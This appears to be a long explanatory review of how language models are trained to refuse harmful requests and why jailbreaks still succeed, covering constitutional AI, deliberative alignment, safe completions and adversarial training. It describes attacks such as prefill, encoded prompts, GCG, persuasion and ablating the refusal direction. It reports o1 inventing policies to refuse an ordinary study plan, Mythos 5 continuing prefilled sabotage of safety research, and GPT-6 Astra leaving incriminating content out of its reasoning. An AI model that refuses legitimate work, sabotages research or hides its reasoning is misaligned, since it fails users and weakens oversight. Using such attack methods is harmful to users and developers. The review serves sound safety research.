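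Crowdworkers then compared models with 52 billion weights and found that, at a given level of helpfulness, the constitutional models were less harmful than older models trained on human labels of harm. The constitutional models also explained their objections, whereas the older models often gave stock replies such as "I can't answer that". But Bai and colleagues had told the crowdworkers to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, and the older models had learned from rankings that rewarded evasion. Some of the advantage therefore comes from a change in the raters' criteria.

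The critiques made little difference for large models, which did almost as well when they rewrote their answers without critiquing them first. Using more principles didn't noticeably improve harmlessness scores either. With too much reinforcement learning, the model became preachy and told people who sent it hostile prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

### Rule-based rewards

A principle like "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the judge to decide what counts as harm. Mu and colleagues instead split OpenAI's policy into narrow statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses" or "criticises the user". They found that language models judge such statements more accurately than they apply a whole policy at once. The policy determines which combination of statements is best for each kind of request. For example, a request for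 criminal advice should get a brief refusal, and one about self-harm should get a sympathetic refusal.

The judge's estimates go straight into the reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x*:

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *R*ₕ(*x*, *y*) + Σ *wᵢφᵢ*(*x*, *y*),

where *R*ₕ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, *φᵢ* is mainly the estimated probability that statement *i* is true, and *wᵢ* is its weight. To set the weights, the researchers generated about 6,700 sets of four answers of known quality and minimised

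max(0, 1 + *R*(worse answer) − *R*(better answer)),

averaged over the pairs. The loss reaches zero once every better answer leads by at least 1. Suppose the helpfulness model gives a harmful answer 2 points, and gives a polite refusal and a scolding one 0.5 each. If refusing adds 2 points, disallowed content subtracts 2 and scolding subtracts 1, the totals become 0, 2.5 and 1.5, which is the right order with big enough gaps.

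People had to label only 518 answers, which the researchers used to refine the judge's instructions. But the judge had to be large, as the biggest one assessed the statements with 93.6% accuracy and the next largest with only 74.8%.

For the final test, members of the research team labelled answers without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | Answers free of disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
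|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety rankings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The combined score is hard to trust, because a model with no safety data scored higher than the one trained on human safety rankings. The safety column covers answers to all 353 requests, 283 of which were harmless. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, 69.3% of the helpfulness-only model's answers were free of disallowed content, compared with 96.0% for rule-based rewards and 99.8% for human rankings. Rule-based rewards greatly reduced over-refusal but allowed more harmful answers than human rankings did.

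### Deliberative alignment

In both methods the policy shapes the training signal, but the assistant is never given the policy's text and has to infer the rules from the answers that earned a high reward. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method for teaching the text itself to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained without safety data. For each prompt, it adds the relevant part of the safety policy to the model's instructions and records the model's reasoning and answer. A second model, which can also read the policy, filters out poor examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the instructions and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, so the model has to learn to recall the rules and apply them. Finally, the model goes through reinforcement learning, in which a reward model with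 access to the policy scores its answers. The method doesn't require people to write or label example answers.

OpenAI used this method for its o-series models. In the o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) compared o1 with GPT-4o, which answers without a chain of thought. On a difficult set of requests for disallowed content, 71.3% of GPT-4o's answers were not unsafe, compared with 92% of o1's. The share of harmless XSTest questions answered rose from 92.4% to 94%. With images, the main change was that o1 refused fewer harmless requests. It answered 96% of them, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, while the share of answers that were not unsafe fell from 99% to 96%. The two models differ in more than their safety training, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from learning the policy.

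A model that reasons about rules can also get the rules wrong. OpenAI ran an automated monitor over 102,443 of o1's chains of thought and found 91 cases in which the model invented a policy and withheld information because of it. In one conversation, o1 refused to help write a study plan for a university application because it reasoned that this was academic cheating.

### From refusal to safe completion

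Deliberative alignment as OpenAI first used it still taught the model to choose between complying and refusing. This works badly for dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful purposes. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who wants exact electrical specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, and who could be running a fireworks display. OpenAI's o3 answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused outright when the same request was worded slightly more suspiciously.

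Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. The supervised stage resembles deliberative alignment but teaches three kinds of response: a direct answer, a safe completion that stays general where details would be dangerous, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is compliance with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A serious violation gets *s* = 0, and a minor one something in between. An answer can earn a high *h* without doing what the user asked, for instance by explaining the refusal well and suggesting a safer route to the same goal.

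The table shows both kinds of training applied to the pyrotechnics request. The numbers are invented, and the reward in the refusal columns is simplified to 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one.

| Answer | Refusal training, request judged harmless | Refusal training, request judged harmful | Safe-completion training (*h* × *s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact specifications | 1 | 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
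| Flat refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| Advice with a few risky details | – | – | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
| General guidance and safer alternatives | – | – | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 |

Under refusal training, the reward depends on how the judge classifies the request, and no response between full compliance and refusal counts as right. Under safe-completion training, a response that gives the exact specifications earns nothing, however innocent the request sounds, and a flat refusal earns little. GPT-5 responded much as expected from the last row. It withheld the specifications, referred the user to safety standards, licensed technicians and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers.

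Multiplying the scores also means that an answer with *s* = 0 gets a combined score of zero, however helpful it is. Safe RLHF instead trains the assistant on reward minus a weighted harm score, so at a fixed weight a sufficiently helpful answer can make up for some harm.

OpenAI had to rewrite its policy to suit the new reward. The old policy prohibited advice or instructions for wrongdoing, while under the new one the test is whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may describe common car theft methods in broad terms. Explicit intent still counts, so the model should refuse even a general question from a user who announces a plan to hurt someone.

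Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The model trained with safe completion gave safer answers to dual-use requests and was about as safe as the other on malicious requests overall, although it gave slightly more unsafe answers to the malicious requests that sought help with illicit acts. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones, but those two models also differ in many other ways.

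Helpfulness improved most on malicious requests, by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. This is partly a result of the scale, which gives a flat refusal 1 and a refusal with safety information 2. The human ratings are more persuasive. Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, against 87% for refusal training. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained answer more helpful 30% of the time; the rest were ties.

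The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, an automated judge rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

### The policies and tests of 2026

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public account of how its models should behave. The version of 29 October 2026 centres on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Harm minimisation still includes firm safety boundaries, but it also requires the model to consider the foreseeable consequences of its actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also removed much of the detailed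 guidance on style, whereas in 2024 its researchers were scoring refusals on whether they contained a short apology.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. That is a serious weakness in a document meant to develop judgement. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully follow the new version, and that the company is looking for training methods to help them do so.

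Anthropic has also moved from short rules towards explanation. The constitution it published in January 2026 is far longer than the 16 principles of 2022, and much of it explains why Anthropic wants the behaviour it describes. Anthropic's Claude models use the document to write training conversations and to rank possible answers.

Safe completion has become a standard measure at OpenAI. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a safe-completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's answers and actions stay within policy. OpenAI ran the tests without the additional safeguards that protect the public product. In some tests, a harmful intention becomes clear only over several messages. In others, the model can act through connected software, and OpenAI scores its actions as well as its final reply. Astra matched or outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across the safety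 evaluations and refused fewer harmless requests. OpenAI also trained it to apply a stricter refusal boundary to users flagged as potentially high-risk.

OpenAI built its main test set from difficult real conversations in which its existing models had not given ideal answers, so the failure rates, like the refusal rates on OR-Bench's hard subset, are a poor guide to ordinary use. The test set may also exaggerate the progress from one model to the next, because it was drawn from the older models' known failures.

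### Self-jailbreaking

Training a model to reason can also undo its refusals. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied open models that had received further training in reasoning, mostly on mathematics or code. They asked the models StrongREJECT's questions without any jailbreak. Fewer than 5% of the answers were harmful before the reasoning training, compared with between 60% and 95% afterwards, depending on the model.

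In many of these failures, the model made up an excuse for the user in its chain of thought. Asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences. Other models treated the question as hypothetical or decided that the user was writing fiction. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking and found it in 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, so it explains only some of them.

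The models could still recognise harmful requests. They labelled the same questions unsafe with 95% to 99% accuracy, and in more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases the chain of thought included a statement that the request was harmful or illegal. The models also had not copied their excuses from their training data. The researchers found none of the common phrases in the 1,000 reasoning examples used to train one of the models, s1.1.

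To see what the excuses did, Yong and Bach used two directions in the activations of s1.1-7B, one tracking the model's willingness to comply with a request and the other tracking the request's perceived harm. They examined 102 cases by hand. After a self-jailbreaking sentence, the compliance score rose by 3.1 on average and the perceived-harm score fell by 2.9. Both scores barely moved when they made the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer contained an excuse. Many refusals returned when they pushed the activations back towards perceived harm after the excuse. This is good evidence that the excuses cause part of the change, at least in this model.

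To remedy this, Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from its starting point with only 50 extra examples of reasoning about safety policies, taken from the 1,000 in STAR-1. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and reasoned as well as before. About 37% of its safe answers still followed a chain of thought that contained an excuse, so the training seems to have made the model less compliant without eliminating the excuses.

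Yong and Bach tested this remedy on harmful requests and reasoning problems, not on harmless requests that sound dangerous. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), safety training with STAR-1 raised the rate at which a 7-billion-weight reasoning model refused such requests on XSTest from 1.6% to 36.4%, and another method, SafePATH, raised it to 41.2%. Mixing fifty examples into the original training may cause a smaller increase, but that needs its own test. Safety also depends on the training method. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), reinforcement learning produced higher safety scores than supervised training on STAR-1 in nearly every category of harm.

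### Whether reasoning makes refusals sturdier

A chain of thought lets a model work out what a disguised request means before answering, which a model that has to answer immediately may not be able to do. In an example that OpenAI published with deliberative alignment, o1 decoded a request written in a simple cipher, identified the encoding as an attempt to get round the policy, and refused.

The same chain of thought can also let a bad argument sway the model. Yong and Bach found that self-jailbreaking sentences from one model can also jailbreak others, which suggests that they work much like an attacker's persuasion. They also cite earlier work in which reasoning models became much safer when researchers prevented them from thinking before they answered. Both findings come largely from models that had learned to reason but not to reason about safety. Extra thinking is therefore a poor defence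 unless training has rewarded the model for reaching the right conclusion.

Even with that training, the benefit shrinks under attack. *STAIR* (2025) reports the scores below for open reasoning models that received deliberative alignment, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is safer. The PAIR attack uses automated search, and the persuasion attack uses a false pretext.

| Model | No jailbreak | PAIR | Persuasion |
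|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| The same with deliberative alignment | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| OpenO1 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| The same with deliberative alignment | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

Deliberative alignment made both models safer in every column and did not make either easier to persuade. The improvement was largest when there was no attack, and OpenO1 gained almost nothing against PAIR. Both are small open models trained with an imitation of OpenAI's method, so these results cannot be used to judge how well OpenAI's own models resist attacks.

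Mowshowitz pointed out in *On Deliberative Alignment* that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's early tests of o1 were essentially designed for models that don't reason over a policy, so new attacks aimed at the chain of thought might do better. He also objected that the method only helps a model follow its written rules more accurately, which is no protection if the rules are wrong or the model has other aims.

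Reading a model's chain of thought can help developers find such problems, but these chains of thought may be getting less informative. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

Some harmful requests are split into fragments, so a model must reason to work out what the user wants. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* tested models on harmful aims scattered through a long text. After safety training with STAR-1 or SafePATH, the model responded safely every time it could find the harmful aim stated outright. It was less reliable when it had to piece the aim together, even though the same training had made it refuse more than a third of XSTest's harmless questions.

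## Why trained refusals can be bypassed

Models that refuse a harmful request when it is stated plainly often comply when the same request is disguised. Researchers have attributed this weakness to the aims of training, the first few words of the answer and the activations inside the model. These explanations overlap, but they differ on whether a jailbroken model fails to detect the harm or detects it and answers anyway, and therefore on what further training could fix.

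### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes jailbreaks to two failures of safety training, one of which it calls competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. If the prompt includes an innocent-looking instruction that rules out the usual refusal, the model must either disobey the instruction or drop the refusal.

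The other failure is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to follow a request in an unusual encoding without having been trained to refuse such requests.

To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues tried 30 kinds of prompt on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, and labelled the answers by hand. They paired two of the attacks with controls that looked similar but removed the conflict between objectives. The table shows how many of the 32 requests drew an on-topic harmful answer.

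| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Model told to open with an enthusiastic phrase | 7 | 0 |
| Control: model told to open with a plain greeting | 2 | 0 |
| Usual wording of refusals forbidden | 8 | 5 |
| Control: usual wording of refusals encouraged | 0 | 0 |
| Text encoding | 11 | 12 |
| A combination of several disguises | 30 | 26 |
| At least one attack worked | 32 | 32 |

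The controls for refusal wording give good evidence of competing objectives, since reversing the instructions removed the effect in both models. The evidence from the opening phrase is weaker, because seven successes against two is a small difference in a set of 32, and Claude resisted both versions.

The best evidence for mismatched generalisation comes from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. The encoding attack worked on only one of the 32 requests, and 29 of the answers were unclear, apparently because the model could not follow the encoding. GPT-4 could follow it, so its greater ability made it more vulnerable to this attack.

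Training against one kind of attack did not protect against others. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it to. It even refused a harmless request presented in the same role-play. Yet each of the 32 harmful requests succeeded when disguised in some other way. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that disguises a model resists individually may succeed when combined, because the combination falls outside what safety training covered.

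Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not by itself solve either problem. In InstructGPT's training, the safety objective competed with the drift penalty and with a term for predicting pretraining text, whatever the model's size. More capable models also understand more kinds of disguised requests. Wei and colleagues argued that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, and that developers may have to start teaching values during pretraining.

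They could not inspect the training of GPT-4 or Claude, so their evidence is indirect. They also counted any on-topic answer as a success, however poor, and Souly and colleagues later criticised this kind of lenient judging. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two failures as a prominent hypothesis.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested mismatched generalisation more directly in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, published in September. They trained open reasoning models on 72,000 trick questions with false premises, wordplay or hidden objectives, and classed fewer than 1% of these as safety-related. They also gave some models ordinary safety training on 5,000 requests, half unsafe and half merely sensitive, none of them jailbreaks. The figures below are for a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model. The first two columns give the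 percentage of answers to attack prompts that a safety classifier flagged, and the last gives the percentage of XSTest's harmless questions that the model refused.

| Training | WildJailbreak | Strata-Sword | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 83.0 | 59.4 | 4.8 |
| Trick questions | 72.0 | 50.0 | 4.4 |
| Safety training | 83.0 | 37.8 | 7.6 |
| Trick questions, then safety training | 73.0 | 25.2 | 8.4 |

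As mismatched generalisation predicts, safety training on plain requests had no effect on WildJailbreak, while training on trick questions, which give practice at seeing through misleading wording, helped a little. But the trick questions slightly raised the attack success rate on Strata-Sword for another model, Qwen3-4B. When Wang and colleagues added them to a stronger existing safety method, the average attack success rate fell only from 17.40% to 15.05%.

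Wang and colleagues also give a simplified mathematical account of when such training should transfer. In outline, the amount by which a disguise changes the model's internal representation of a request is at most

ρ × (*a* cos α + *L* sin α).

Here ρ is the size of the change in the request's surface features, and α is the angle between that change and the kinds of variation covered in training. *a* shrinks as the model gets better at the training questions, while *L* is the model's sensitivity to variation that training did not cover. Only *a* matters when α is 0°, so training can make the model steady, but only *L* matters at 90°, where this training does not guarantee steadiness. The researchers did not measure these quantities in their models, so the formula explains the results only qualitatively.

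### Refusals only a few words deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked for the weakness in the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a model's answer. When they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

Starting an answer with a refusal can make even a model without safety training look safe. The pretrained version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had learned in pretraining that text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore make a model score well on safety tests simply by making such openings likely.

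To check whether real models had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues collected harmful answers to the same instructions from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. For each position *k* in a harmful answer *y* to a prompt *x*, they calculated

KL( *p*(next token | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₖ₋₁) ‖ *q*(next token | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₖ₋₁) ),

where *p* gives the safety-trained model's probabilities and *q* those of the pretrained model. Both models receive the prompt and the first *k* − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, and the divergence measures how differently they predict the next token. In both the Llama and the Gemma models it was far higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the pretrained model would.

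The probability that a model gives a harmful answer is the probability that it writes the opening multiplied by the probability that it then writes the rest. Suppose safety training cuts the first probability from 0.5 to 0.0001 but leaves the second at 0.8. The probability of the whole answer falls from 0.4 to 0.00008, and the model passes ordinary tests. But an attacker who can prefill the opening, that is, write it on the model's behalf, gets the rest 80% of the time.

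Ordinary training does little to change how a model continues after a harmful opening. Human-written example answers do not begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so it gets little training on what should follow one.

Qi and colleagues therefore wrote 256 training examples in which a refusal interrupts a harmful answer. Half the time the model trained on the refusal alone, and otherwise the refusal followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They mixed in harmless instructions to preserve the model's usefulness. DOOR, described earlier, builds the same idea into its loss. The table gives the percentage of harmful instructions to which Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful answer.

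| Attack | Before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Automated search (GCG), same instructions | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Automated search (GCG), AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings, same instructions | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The prefill results are impressive, but the attacks closely resembled the training examples. The fall in GCG's success is better evidence that shallow refusals are a cause of jailbreaks, because none of the examples contained that attack. GCG searches for text that makes a model likely to begin its answer by agreeing, so a model that can recover from such an opening should resist GCG better. The attack still succeeded on nearly one request in five. The model became only slightly less useful, with judges preferring its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from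 51.8%.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that preference training can also act deeper into an answer. The paper compares standard DPO with a version that trains in stages, and measures how strongly each suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers. Between token positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. The staged version also resisted prefill attacks better.

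The shallowness of refusals also helps explain why later fine-tuning removes them so easily, because fine-tuning changes the model's predictions most at the first few tokens of a response. But shallowness cannot explain every jailbreak, since DOOR's similar training did little against multi-turn attacks.

### What the activations show

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for refusal inside 13 open chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. In each model, they found that refusal largely depended on one direction, a fixed pattern across the activations. Removing this direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses might be dangerous.

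Removing the refusal direction raised the attack success rate on 159 HarmBench behaviours from 7.0% to 79.2% for Qwen 7B. For Llama 2 7B, the rate reached 79.9% without Meta's system prompt but only 22.6% with it, so the system prompt supported refusals in some way that removing the direction did not fully undo. Arditi and colleagues also found that one kind of jailbreak, the odd strings of text produced by automated searches, suppresses this direction.

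Later work complicates the claim that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026) describes research by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions, each of which could control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals made because a request was unsafe, unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety refusals resembled one another most. Yet shifting the activations along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of features that all the refusals share, alongside others that shape the style of each. A single direction is therefore too simple to describe refusal fully, but it can still be used to turn refusal on or off.

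A jailbreak can suppress refusal even when the model's activations still mark the request as harmful. *Minionese* also describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and showed that some jailbreaks had this effect. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found something similar partway through harmful answers. When the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, the activations at that marker distinguished harmful from harmless text, and the distinction became clearer as the answer got longer. The activations at the answer's own words distinguished them much less clearly. The model had information about the harm, but that information wasn't controlling which word came next.

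*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) measures the refusal direction in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and reports that refusals weaken when a model has to answer a multiple-choice question with a letter. This fits the competing-objectives explanation well, since the model cannot both follow the required format and refuse.

Safety training may also leave harmful abilities in place. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT2-medium less abusive, training it on up to 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke abuse, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. But the weights that promoted toxic words had barely changed. Small shifts across the model's layers had made the activations less likely to trigger those weights, and the researchers could easily restore the toxic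 behaviour.

GPT2-medium is a small model from 2019, and producing fewer insults differs from refusing a request, so current safety training may not work in exactly this way. Still, the result agrees with Arditi and colleagues' finding that models can give detailed harmful answers once refusal is disabled.

### Refusal-escape directions

Most of this evidence describes particular models and attacks. In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) ask whether the structure of the models makes jailbreaks hard to avoid. A model converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers, so a harmful prompt and its jailbroken version are two points in a space with many dimensions. Chen and colleagues imagine moving from one point to the other in tiny steps and track how the model's behaviour changes.

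They assume that, near a harmful prompt, only certain directions of change affect the model's interpretation of the prompt as harmful. Call this set of directions *U*. Any small change at right angles to *U* leaves the interpretation as it was. Let *g* be the gradient of a signal that rises as the model moves from refusing towards answering, so *g* points in the direction that raises the signal fastest. The refusal-escape direction is what remains of *g* after removing the part that lies in *U*:

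*r* = *g* − *P*(*g*),

where *P* projects onto *U*. If a small change δ leaves the harmful interpretation alone, it shifts the signal by about *r* · δ.

Suppose there are only two dimensions, only the first affects the harmful interpretation, and *g* = (3, 4). Then *r* = (0, 4). A step of 0.5 in the second dimension moves the model 2 units towards answering without changing its interpretation of the request. In an ideally safe model, *r* would be zero near every harmful prompt, and only a change in the harmful meaning could affect whether the model refused.

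Chen and colleagues prove that *r* is exactly the sum of contributions from different parts of the model. One contribution, the terminal source, comes from the final layer and is the part of the answer-or-refuse signal that does not line up with the harmful interpretation at all. Two others come from the steps that rescale activations and the connections that carry activations past each layer. These three contributions are zero everywhere only under special conditions. The remaining contributions, from the attention and feed-forward layers, generally have to cancel them for *r* to be zero.

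The trade-off with usefulness follows from a second assumption, that the relevant quantities are analytic functions. Analytic functions are so smooth that their values in any small region determine their values throughout the connected region around it. So if the attention and feed-forward layers exactly cancel the escape directions near harmful prompts, their combined effect on harmless prompts in the same connected region is also fixed. If good answers to those harmless prompts require a different effect, no setting of the weights can both cancel the escape directions and produce those answers.

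This theorem applies only to exact elimination. A smooth function can be almost zero in one region and large in another, so a model could in principle have escape directions too weak for any attacker to use and still answer harmless prompts well. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that partial suppression may be enough, and they do not prove that the two demands conflict in every real model. The theorem also does not give the number of harmless requests a developer must sacrifice to stop a given share of jailbreaks. Finally, it deals with continuous changes, but real prompts consist of whole tokens, so proving that some prompt must succeed requires other assumptions.

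The next experiments covered five open models and five kinds of automated attack, with 100 successful jailbreaks for each combination. Adding empty placeholders where a jailbreak would insert text was enough to create an escape direction that had been absent. The terminal source contributed most consistently. Along the path from harmful prompt to jailbreak, the escape direction accounted for nearly all of the local movement towards answering.

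These results depend heavily on how Chen and colleagues defined the quantities. They took *U* to be the single direction that most affected refusal at the original prompt, so the escape direction there was zero by definition. Any influence that the placeholders added outside that one direction counted as escape. The experiments also included only successful jailbreaks. The researchers leave comparisons with failed attacks to future work, along with tests of whether suppressing these directions prevents jailbreaks.

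### Where the explanations disagree

If disguises work by hiding the harm from the model, its activations should stop marking the request as harmful. Mismatched generalisation fits this most naturally, although a model could also recognise harm in an unfamiliar form without having learned to refuse it there. With competing objectives, shallow refusals and escape directions, the activations can still mark the request as harmful. The evidence shows that they often do, at least in open models. The reasoning models that Yong and Bach studied also labelled requests as harmful even though they complied with them.

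The explanations also imply different remedies. If the problem is coverage, wider training data should help, as it did somewhat in Wang and colleagues' experiments. If refusals are too shallow, training on recoveries should help most against attacks that control the opening of the response, as it did for Qi and colleagues. Neither remedy removes the conflict between following instructions and refusing. Chen and colleagues' theorem implies that eliminating the vulnerability may make a model less useful, but the small loss in Qi and colleagues' experiment suggests that the vulnerability can be reduced with little loss of usefulness.

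Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June 2026, shows that prefill remained a weakness in frontier models. The two models share the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards, so Anthropic ran most of these tests on Mythos 5. When given plain harmful requests without a system prompt, Mythos 5 gave harmless answers 97.09% of the time, compared with 97.71% for Sonnet 4.6 and 95.86% for Mythos Preview. Yet Mythos Preview was the least susceptible of the three to prefill, while Mythos 5 and Sonnet 4.6 were about equally susceptible. How often a model refuses plain requests is therefore a poor guide to how it responds when its answer is prefilled with harmful text.

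In that test, another AI model inserted whole harmful turns into the conversation as if Claude had written them. Claude then began a new turn and could have refused in its opening words, so a theory about the first few tokens of an answer does not by itself explain why Claude would carry on. The results fit better with a broader tendency to stay consistent with the conversation so far.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found the same tendency in a pre-release version of Mythos 5. It gave the model records of work in which the model appeared to have been sabotaging AI safety research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. It never started such sabotage in the institute's unprompted tests. The institute cautions that models may never encounter such records in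 real use, and that all the models could distinguish its tests from real use when asked.

Qi and colleagues studied prefills that make the model finish an incomplete answer, which Anthropic considers a more powerful attack. Since Opus 4.6, Anthropic has generally not let outside users do this with new Claude models. This restriction works only because Anthropic runs the models itself. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can still write the start of its answers.

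## Adversarial training with written attacks

Anthropic can stop outsiders from writing the start of Claude's answer, but not from writing the prompt. Training on a list of known jailbreaks helps only until attackers change their approach, so adversarial training repeats the search for attacks as the model changes.

### The min-max problem

The method comes from image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture can make a program misidentify it. Madry and colleagues introduced the standard defence in 2017. For a language model, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

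the average over harmful requests *b* of [ max over *x* in *A*(*b*) of ℓ(θ, *x*) ].

*A*(*b*) is the set of all prompts that ask for *b*, plainly or in disguise. The loss ℓ is large when the model responds to the prompt *x* with harmful help. For each request, the attacker picks the prompt with the highest loss, and the developer picks the weights that make the loss on these prompts as low as possible. The attacker chooses after the developer has fixed the weights, as happens once a company has released a model.

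Finding attacks on image models is manageable. The attacker may change each pixel only slightly, and because brightness varies continuously, the gradient shows how to adjust all the pixels at once. Text is made of discrete tokens, so the gradient can only suggest replacements, and the attacker has to run the model to find out whether they work. There are also far too many possible texts to try them all, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different texts of 20 tokens. Some researchers avoid this search by attacking the model's activations instead of its text.

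Mazeika and colleagues describe another difference. An altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, so its original label is still correct. An attack on a language model can be any text, so someone has to decide how the model should respond.

Because the search is so hard, training uses the worst prompt the search finds, which may be far from the true maximum. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 30% of role-play attacks and 40% of attacks written in a cipher, and the search produces only role-play. Training might cut the role-play figure to 1% and leave the cipher figure at 40%, but the developer would see a nearly perfect score because the search found no cipher attacks.

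A round of training has four steps:

1. A person, a program or another language model searches for prompts that draw harmful answers from the current model.
2. The developer specifies the right behaviour for each prompt. This can be a refusal or safe completion for the model to imitate, or a judge that scores the model's own answers.
3. Training makes safe answers more likely. The developer usually mixes in harmless requests so that the model stays useful.
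4. The search starts again on the updated model.

Without the last step, this is ordinary safety training on a fixed set of attacks. Jain and colleagues tried that in 2023 and got poor results. In the same year, Ge and colleagues generated new attacks four times during training.

### From human red teams to R2D2

At first, people did most of the searching for attacks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all tested their early chat models with red teams, which attack a system on behalf of its developer. People are inventive but slow. Programs can produce attacks in bulk, but according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, they often repeated known strategies or came up with new ones that didn't work.

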